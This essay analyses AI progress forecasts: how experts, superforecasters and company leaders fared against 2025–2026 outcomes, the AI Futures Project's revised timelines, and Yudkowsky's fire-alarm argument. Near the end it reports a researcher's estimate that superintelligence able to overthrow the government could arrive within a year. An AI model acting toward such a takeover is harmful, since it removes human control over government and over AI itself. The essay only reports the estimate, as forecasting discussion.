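Few respondents seemed to know how much their colleagues disagreed with them. Individual forecasts varied widely, yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher. Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else did, although both groups could read the same papers.

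### Forecasts that have come due

The survey of December 2024 had over 1,000 respondents but was not published until 2026, when some of its forecasts were already out of date. Its median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The combined forecast a year earlier had been 27 years, or about 2050. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey and about 28 years earlier than the median forecast. It solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

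Todd (2026) reports that 2054 figure in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares forecasts made over the previous 18 months by AI researchers, company leaders, the general public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics). Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. One of LEAP's questions uses METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model completes with a given success rate, such as 80%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person.

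| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
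| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a Millennium-type problem | Researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most, so the typical panellist was further off than the table shows. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things that company leaders expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

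Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

The LEAP panel's forecast about the Millennium problems was also better than the researchers'. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered between mid-August and mid-September 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A solution in 2026 is consistent with a 60% chance by 2040, but if we spread that chance evenly over the roughly 15 years, it comes to about 4% a year, so the panel would have thought a solution by late 2026 very unlikely. Todd himself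 gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

### How far to trust the comparison

The six tests in Todd's table are closer to two or three independent ones, because anyone who misjudged the pace of AI progress was wrong on most of them. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue or AI would return to its earlier pace. Many forecasters, including him, aimed somewhere between the two. The faster pace continued, which raised scores in mathematics and programming, lengthened time horizons and probably increased revenue.

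The period is also short, and AI progress during it was unusually fast. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he isn't a neutral judge. Critics had accused his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of repeating company hype, and his comparison largely clears him of that. But he also reports his own failures, and his forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Other results from 2025 went against the pattern. Respondents to a 2025 forecasting survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software faults, to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached only 81%. The same respondents predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies actually earned.

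These figures come from Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In April 2025, they and other members of the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They included specific numbers so that they could check the scenario later. For each kind of prediction, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. At 75% of the predicted pace, for example, an event that the scenario placed twelve months after publication would happen after sixteen months.

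They concluded in February 2026 that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. It reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, four months later than leading companies did in the scenario. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it was helping when the scenario began.

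The overall grade of 65% comes from averaging over kinds of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. On time horizons, AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace of the published forecast, whose graph contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of the forecast the two had meant to publish. They graded their own predictions, but have published every prediction and result for others to check.

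Todd adds that *AI 2027* described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecast. They should therefore have expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario, roughly as they have. Still, a scenario that many readers had considered extreme was closer to events than most experts' forecasts. It also underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

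### The panel's forecast of AGI

In April and May 2026, before most of the year's mathematical results, LEAP's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters gave the same chance but a slightly earlier median year, 2047. Both groups used the strict definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation.

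A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report describes the event differently, as a system outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This requires better work than the 90th percentile, though it may be less strict about the range of occupations. If some panellists had the stricter description in mind, the 2050 date partly reflects forecasts of a later event.

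Panellists were also predicting what other panellists would agree on, and that agreement can come later than the event itself. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the panel in 2025, it reported, based on a similar question, that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it later corrected the wording because panellists had been predicting their colleagues' verdict.

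A forecast with a debatable definition is still better than one with none. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich predicts "AGI 2027" in his latest *State of AI Report* without defining AGI, so nobody will be able to score the prediction as right or wrong. Most of the report's ten predictions for the previous year, however, had clear conditions. By the report's own scoring, two came true, five partly came true and three failed.

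AI nearly reached one of the panel's year-end forecasts before the survey had closed. When the survey began on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

### Whether being close to the work helped

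If the three preconditions are good guides, the people closest to AI research should forecast it best, because they are the ones who would see a route to AGI or notice their work getting easier. Todd's ranking gives this some support, with company leaders first, then AI experts, then the public and superforecasters.

Researchers were particularly bad at forecasting AI's progress in their own kind of work. In 2023, Grace's team asked them when each of 39 tasks would become feasible for AI. They expected most within ten years, including folding laundry and writing a song that could pass for a new one by a popular artist. They put only a few further off, including researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years) and proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish (22 years). When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take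 over, they most often named one in computing and mathematics, ahead of science, medicine and management. Three years later, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and had settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

This fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that people judge how hard a job is for a machine by how hard it feels to them. There are also innocent explanations. The question came just after one about AI researchers, which may have put computing in respondents' minds. Respondents also know more about what their own work involves, though that knowledge seems to have made their forecasts worse.

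Researchers inside the companies may know better than other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical than company staff that AI progress would become explosive. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before fits the company staff's view somewhat better, though a doubling is far from explosive. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of progress would happen in two, and superforecasters gave 8%. That threefold speed-up is larger than the one METR estimated, and it is too early to say which group was right.

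Insiders can also be wrong in the same direction for years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for tools to slow the automation of AI research if necessary. One of them, Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade, wrote that its speed kept surprising her "no matter how often I update my predictions". A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised by slow progress about as often as by fast progress, so someone who is always surprised by speed should change their forecasts by more than feels right.

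Surveys of people close to the subject are also affected by who chooses to work on it. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a survey in which the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040 and people who attended AGI conferences gave the earliest dates. They may have known more, or they may have attended because they already thought AGI was close. The same paper mentions a 1973 survey in which most respondents put human-level AI at least 50 years away, so the researchers who told Darrach "give us 15 years" in 1970 were probably more hopeful than their field as a whole.

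Superforecasters have been catching up, though they have no special closeness to AI. In spring 2026, their median forecast was that AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts' median. Since the previous summer, they had also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. Their initial forecasts were too low, but they seem to have learned faster than the experts from the same public evidence.

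### Whether company leaders were right for good reasons

Todd's verdict on company leaders is kinder than that of the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that marks well-known predictions as hits or misses. By August it had settled five, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. They were Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. (Altman had actually written that they "may".)

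The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. If something predicted for 2025 happens in 2026, the Ledger counts it as a miss, while Todd counts it as only a short delay. The Ledger also collects "the loudest" claims, which tend to be bold predictions rather than cautious ones. It doesn't include the researchers who expected AI to take until 2054 to solve a Millennium problem, although their error was far larger than Amodei's.

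It is harder to tell why the leaders did well, though they had some advantages. They see models months before the public does, so a forecast for the next six months can partly describe something that already exists. They also know their own sales and decide how much to spend on computing power. These advantages help with predictions a year or so ahead, but much less with the date of AGI, unless AGI is already very close.

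A simpler explanation is that leaders nearly always predict rapid progress, and progress was rapid. A leader with real insight and one who predicts rapid progress out of habit would both have scored well over these 18 months, so the scores barely help us tell them apart. For that, we would need a slowdown that some leaders had predicted. Simon was at least as close to the work as today's leaders, and he confidently predicted rapid progress in a period that turned out slow.

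It would also help to know whether leaders correctly predicted which things would move quickly and which slowly. Some evidence comes from the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, which was roughly right about revenue and computing power but predicted much faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. Todd was right that AI would improve quickly while most of the economy carried on as normal. Someone who expected everything about AI to go fast would have been wrong about the economy.

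### Why a good record on benchmarks may not carry over to AGI

In August 2025, Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030. They reached 94% thirteen months after his forecast, so they rose between four and five times as fast as he expected. Dividing LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI by the same factor would shorten it to about five years and put AGI in 2031, but this assumes that experts are as wrong about AGI as Todd was about FrontierMath.

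But errors in forecasting benchmarks don't necessarily carry over to forecasts of AGI. Under LEAP's definition, AGI arrives only when AI has mastered the slowest of the necessary abilities. Suppose AGI needs ten abilities, and a forecaster expects nine of them in 2035 and the tenth in 2050. If the nine arrive in 2026 and the tenth in 2050, the forecaster has made nine large errors but is still right about when AGI arrives. Most of the questions in Todd's comparison are about things that AI was already improving at quickly, since forecasters have little interest in a test on which every model scores zero.

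The nine early abilities might also speed up the tenth, particularly if AI research is one of the nine. In that case, their early arrival is good evidence that AGI will come sooner. How much sooner depends on how far automated research can go without the tenth ability, and benchmark forecasts don't test this.

People who forecast test scores also get regular feedback, which Kahneman and Klein considered necessary for skilled judgement. Todd had corrected two of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and he writes that his later forecasts were more accurate. People who forecast AGI don't get this chance to correct their mistakes. A similar worry applies to AI forecasting systems. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers them at least as good as top humans on ordinary questions, but thinks researchers still have to find out how much worse they do on unusual kinds of question.

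Specific questions also make experts less confident, which suggests that some of their predictions of distant AGI have little basis. Yudkowsky recalled a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively. One said AI would not score 80% or more on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best score had been between 50% and 60%, and within months it rose to about 70%.

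### Extending trends instead

The main alternative to relying on an expert's feeling is to measure past progress and extrapolate from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that models based on trends in computing power forecast AGI in the 2030s, as do prediction markets, while the latest large survey at the time forecast high-level machine intelligence in 2047.

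The two methods can give different forecasts of METR's time horizon. Going from 1.5 hours in late April 2026 to the 3.4 hours that the experts forecast by the end of December would mean doubling about every seven months. According to Lee, the AI Futures Project was then using a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, cut from 5.5.

| Assumed doubling time | Time horizon at the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours in April |
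|---|---|
| 7 months (implied by LEAP's median expert) | 3.4 hours |
| 5.5 months | 4.3 hours |
| 4 to 4.5 months | 5.5 to 6.4 hours |

After the May result of just over three hours, the fast trend looked much more likely than the experts' median. Todd's own forecast had been 6 hours. The experts had in effect predicted that progress would slow, perhaps without meaning to.

People often do this because they expect things that double to grow by the same amount each time. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, they may expect 6% next, but if it is doubling, the next scores are 8%, 16% and 32%. Todd admits he didn't fully appreciate this when he made his early forecasts. The doubling has to stop before the score passes 100%, but it can take a test from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a few rounds.

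Forecasters who extend a trend still have to judge which trend to extend. The constant-speed calculations based on Hanson's question were also extrapolations, and they put human-level AI centuries away. In 2025, forecasters could extend either the slower progress from before 2024 or the faster progress since, and Todd went wrong by choosing a rate between the two.

People who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026), and that prediction can now be checked. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin statistically indistinguishable from a tie.

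Extrapolating from earlier rounds of the same contest, however, would have led to the opposite conclusion, that AI was falling further behind. The AI team lost by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 8.9 in the fourth, and 17.7 and 20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. A few noisy results were a poor basis for predicting the gap, even though they measured it directly.

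Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) measured AI's progress on tasks closer to ordinary jobs than mathematics or forecasting contests are. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. They found that AI improved gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps. If this continues, they expect models to succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

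A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. The success rate rose from 60% to 70% in five quarters, so the odds of success grew by a factor of 1.56, from 1.5:1 to about 2.3:1. If the odds keep growing at that rate until the start of 2030, they reach about 11.5:1, or a 92% success rate.

Success in this study means work of "minimally sufficient quality", whereas LEAP's AGI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, including the parts of a job that can't be written as a text task. Someone could therefore accept the whole extrapolation to 2030 and still think 2050 is a reasonable date for AGI as LEAP defines it.

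## Why the signs that AGI is near can be disputed

People can agree that AI has passed a milestone, such as beating a Go champion or proving a famous conjecture, and still disagree about whether AGI is any closer. AI may have passed it because AI has become more capable in general, or because the task needed less intelligence than people had thought. Usually both are true to some extent, and the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Yudkowsky therefore expected people to keep arguing about every sign of AGI until AGI arrived.

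### Why early successes often turn out to be easy

AI enthusiasts complain that as soon as a computer can do something, people stop calling it AI. Yudkowsky thought people had some justification for doing so. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task needs or how easily a program can do it by a shortcut, so the first impressive tasks that AI manages will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. If a program did something impressive in 1974, he argued, this was because the task had an easy solution, not because AI was advanced.

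Suppose, as an invented example, that 500 of 1,000 tasks have a shortcut and the other 500 need general ability. Each year, researchers have a 20% chance of finding the shortcut to a task that has one, but only a 2% chance of solving a task that needs general ability. In the first year, they solve 100 tasks with shortcuts and 10 without, so 91% of the solved tasks had a shortcut.

The longer a task goes unsolved, the less likely it is to have a shortcut. After twenty years, researchers have found all but about 6 of the 500 shortcuts, while about 334 of the tasks that need general ability are still unsolved.

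| Year in which researchers solve the task | Chance that it had a shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1st | 91% |
| 6th | 78% |
| 11th | 57% |
| 21st | 15% |

By this reasoning, AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss, because mathematicians had looked for an easy proof for 167 years. But they were looking for shortcuts that a person could use. Some shortcuts might work only for a machine, such as trying far more combinations of known methods than anyone has time for, and people have been looking for those for only a few years.

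The example also assumes that AI's chance of solving a task by general ability stays at 2% a year. If better AI raised that chance to 20%, a newly solved task would be as likely as not to have needed general ability. The same achievement is therefore stronger evidence of general ability to someone who already thinks AI has become more general, so two people can look at the same proof and each keep roughly the view they started with.

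### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

Some people once thought that a computer would need to be well on the way to AGI before it could become world chess champion. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second on chips built for chess and scored them using rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Yudkowsky concluded that people had learned only a little about progress in AI, and had mostly learned that a machine can play chess superbly with methods that are hardly any use elsewhere.

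Yudkowsky drew a different conclusion from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. AlphaGo also searched ahead, but it used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge who was winning. The networks had learned to do this from about 30 million positions in human games and then by playing against themselves. To Yudkowsky, these looked like fairly general methods applied to Go, so he thought existing methods could go further towards generality than he had expected. He also concluded that the human brain's ability to learn was easier to match than he had believed, though he didn't think AlphaGo's method would lead all the way to AGI.

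One can check a judgement like this by trying the method on other problems. In December 2017 DeepMind published AlphaZero, a program that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beat the strongest existing program at each. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the method was much more general than Deep Blue's. But all three are two-player games with fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear result, so a sceptic could still say that DeepMind had found a shortcut for that kind of game.

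People disagreed about what they had expected a computer's win at Go to show. Yudkowsky wrote that some had named it as something we would see only shortly before AGI. One commenter asked who had said this, having heard only that Go would take another ten years or more. A second commenter had put Go on a list of such signs, and became far more worried when AlphaGo won.

### One system and ten unrelated tasks

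A sceptic can explain away ten milestones one at a time if ten different programs passed them, but this is much harder if a single system passed them all. Suppose one system learns ten apparently unrelated tasks within a year. With the same invented numbers, the chance that a given task has a shortcut and that researchers find it that year is 50% × 20%, or 10%. If the tasks are independent, the chance that this happens for all ten is one in ten billion. If there is a 2% chance that general ability arrives that year and handles all ten tasks, general ability is 200 million times as likely an explanation as ten separate shortcuts.

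A ratio that large is not credible, because it holds only if the tasks are unrelated. If there is also a 1% chance that researchers find a single trick that year which works on all ten tasks but on little else, general ability is only twice as likely as the trick. General ability is then 67% likely rather than almost certain.

AI's most famous results of 2026 were in mathematics and programming, the fields where checkable answers make training easiest. Someone who considers training on checkable answers a shortcut can accept every one of those results and still doubt that AI is close to doing most human work. However, the same models also translate, summarise documents and hold long conversations, none of which a program can simply mark right or wrong. Checkable answers can explain why AI is so much better at some things than others, but not why a single system does so many different things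 tolerably well.

### Asking what AI won't be able to do

People have less to argue about afterwards if they commit to predictions in advance. Yudkowsky sought such a commitment when he asked the panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing AI could not do within two years. He reasoned that if they knew enough to rule out AGI for decades, they should have been able to list much smaller things they could rule out for two years, but only two of them answered.

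One panellist named a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, where guessing gives 50%. A typical schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", and the reader has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

The forecast about Winograd schemas barely came true. In February 2019, about when the two years ended, OpenAI reported a score of around 71% for GPT-2. Later that year, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had a model that scored 90%.

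Those researchers suspected that models were exploiting associations between words rather than using common sense, so they wrote a harder test, WinoGrande, from which they removed problems that gave such clues. The best models scored between 59% and 79% on it, compared with 94% for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. So even when an expert had chosen the milestone in advance, people still had to ask whether AI had improved or the test had been easy. Yudkowsky's question is a good way to expose confidence that isn't based on anything specific, but to prevent this dispute, the panellists would also have had to say what they would conclude if they turned out to be wrong.

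The question is still useful for comparing people with different timelines. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) put a version of it to Kokotajlo and to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year. By the end of 2027 it should be fairly easy to judge both forecasts, at least on video games and simple chores.

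### Definitions that move

Hassabis has proposed a test of AGI, sometimes called the Einstein test. Developers would train an AI only on what people knew in, say, 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no physicist alive in 1911 could have passed. Even if AI outperformed nine out of ten professionals, someone who adopts this test could still say that AGI hasn't arrived.

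His timelines have nevertheless shortened. Early in 2024 Hassabis said he wouldn't be surprised to see something like AGI within a decade. By July 2025 he gave it a 50% chance by 2030. If a forecaster's definition of AGI has also changed, anyone who records only the date will misjudge how far the forecaster's view has moved. Someone who keeps the same date but raises the requirement from a good graduate's ability to Einstein's creativity now expects AI to progress much faster. It isn't clear that Hassabis has raised his requirement, since he has long said that AGI should have all the cognitive abilities people have, which would include Einstein's.

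The result of the Einstein test could also be disputed. Everything that survives from before 1911 is a tiny fraction of what a modern model trains on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. If it passed, people would look for later physics in that data. They could also say that the problem was easier than it looks. Einstein had found the central idea, that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, by 1907, and the mathematician David Hilbert arrived at essentially the same equations within days of him in 1915.

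Companies can also lower the standard for AGI, as critics suspected when OpenAI's president announced AGI without defining it. Sceptics tend to raise the standard. In 2017, Yudkowsky predicted that even in the last years before AGI, prominent researchers would point out that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and sceptics now point to its poor memory and its trouble with messy practical work instead.

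Moving the bar like this isn't necessarily dishonest. Someone may have sincerely believed that conversation needed general intelligence and then learned that it didn't, as people learned about chess. But a sceptic who moves the bar every time has a view that no evidence could change. A fair way to check for this is to ask the sceptic what AI would have to do next year to change their mind, and to write down the answer.

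### The smoke experiment

Yudkowsky's comparison with a fire alarm comes from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a small wall vent. They stopped the experiment if nobody had reported the smoke after six minutes, by which time it was thick enough to obscure their vision.

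| Who was in the room | How many reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |
| Three students | At least one student in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |

If three students had each been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). The students who sat with the actors coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but nine out of ten carried on with the questionnaire.

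The experiment was small, but the general finding has held up fairly well. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies totalling more than 7,700 participants and found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. The effect was weaker when the danger was obvious. This fits Yudkowsky's use of the experiment, because the danger from AGI is not obvious.

Yudkowsky thinks the students held back because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he couldn't remember an alarm that had turned out to be for a real fire. People leave the building anyway, because once everyone has heard the alarm, nobody looks foolish for going. On this account, many people feel uncertain about AGI mostly because they worry about what others think. Yudkowsky suggests checking this by imagining that you and everyone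 else on Earth think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and that everyone agrees what people should do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date isn't the main reason you hesitate.

Latané and Darley's interviews suggest a different explanation. Most students who had stayed put said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire but was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a truth gas. If they were being honest, the others' calm had changed what they believed, not just what they dared to do. An alarm that only made it respectable to worry about AGI would have little effect on researchers who sincerely thought AGI was far away, and most researchers said it was far away in surveys that didn't publish their names.

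Some of Yudkowsky's readers also doubted his account of alarms. One said they felt just as awkward when an alarm went off, and usually ignored alarms. Another pointed out that schools drill children to respond to them, and suggested that people could practise for AGI the same way by choosing a fairly arbitrary event in advance and agreeing to act when it happened. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is roughly this kind of alarm, though the company wrote the policy and decides whether it has met the threshold.

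### Grace's criticism

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, criticised the comparison in her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She agreed that groups can fail to act because each member is waiting for the others to look worried. But she doubted that ordinary fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes, and argued that people have many other ways to overcome this inaction.

The experiment is a poor model of the argument over AI in some obvious ways. The students were in a room for a few minutes and had little reason to talk. AI researchers have had years to discuss the danger, look for more evidence and take small steps that make the next one less embarrassing for others. Governments have spent heavily to limit climate change although no single event made everyone agree it was time to act. Similarly, AI companies wrote safety policies, and over a thousand of their employees signed *Pacing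 the Frontier* in July 2026, while experts' forecasts for AGI still ranged from the following year to the second half of the century.

Grace's criticism therefore seems right about action, and Yudkowsky was too pessimistic if he meant that nobody would act without an alarm. That leaves his narrower claim that no sign before AGI will bring general agreement that it is near, which still matters for anyone who plans to wait for agreement. He noticed in MIRI's early days that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. Someone who waits for clear evidence about AGI before making a decision can also wait indefinitely, since there will always be respectable people who say the evidence isn't clear yet.

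### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI. The report was closer to a clear warning that AGI was near than anything forecasters had seen before. It came from an independent organisation with access to a leading company's internal data. Five days later, the AI Futures Project changed its forecasts.

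In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it, even if those humans were the best in the world. The group's members estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in their famous scenario.

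The group has revised its dates several times since it published that scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Somewhat later than 2027 | Somewhat later than 2027 |
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
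| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row gives dates for a harder milestone than an Automated Coder, so the latest change is larger than the difference between the dates. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so his forecast moved by about a year. Lifland's moved by more than two years, since in August he didn't expect even an Automated Coder until 2030.

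Some of the reasons for these changes resemble Yudkowsky's preconditions. In April, the AI Futures Project mostly cited faster trends in METR's measurements. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would have to manage, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group also gave a little weight to company researchers' continued predictions that AI would soon automate AI research.

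In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that three methods of forecasting when the Automated Coder would arrive gave quite similar dates. The methods were based on the length of task AI could do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. Their agreement made the group slightly more confident. Less than three months later, METR's estimate surprised everyone in the group. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. The agreement between methods did little to guard against this surprise, perhaps because the same people had chosen the assumptions behind all three.

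The November forecast also combines several methods.

| Method | Forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" (its judgement about which experiments to run) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point gained on a general score of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
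| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent either, because they all rely on recent data from one company or on METR's reading of it. The earliest date is the least convincing. It is based on only the few runs that match METR's estimate, from a model that has just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

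How far anyone should move from 4% depends on how often METR would report such a high figure if it were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report it in 80% of cases where AI really was speeding up progress that much. If METR would also report it in 3% of other cases, the chance that the speed-up is real rises from 4% to 53%. If it would do so in 15% of them, the chance rises only to 18%. METR itself would not have been surprised if the overall rate of progress were only 1.3 times the old one, so the 15% assumption isn't unreasonable. The group also had other evidence, but called the report the biggest single reason for its change.

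### People who thought the change was overdue

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was surprised that anyone was surprised. "You should have made a lot of these updates months ago," he wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He pointed out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that people inside the companies had been saying loudly that progress was accelerating.

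The principle behind this is sound. If you are confident that a report will say something, you should already believe it, and reading the report should barely change your mind. But Mowshowitz underrates how much the source matters. A company that is about to sell shares would probably say that its research was accelerating even if it weren't. An outside evaluator such as METR has much less reason to, so a person could reasonably discount the company's claim and then change their mind when METR largely confirmed it.

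Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, goes further, giving a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

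### The case against 2027

The economist Karthik Tadepalli published an explanation of METR's findings that largely endorsed them. About two weeks later he had become uncomfortable with that position, and he gave his reasons in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

The most important reason for doubt is that METR studied how fast AI is automating AI research, not whether automated research leads to AI that beats experts at everything. The AI Futures Project treats getting from one to the other as more of the same work, but people with long timelines usually dispute this. They expect AI to need data from other fields, such as how managers handle disputes or how engineers fix problems on site, which an automated researcher in a data centre can't necessarily get, even if it works faster. The report gave people who held this view in October no reason to abandon it.

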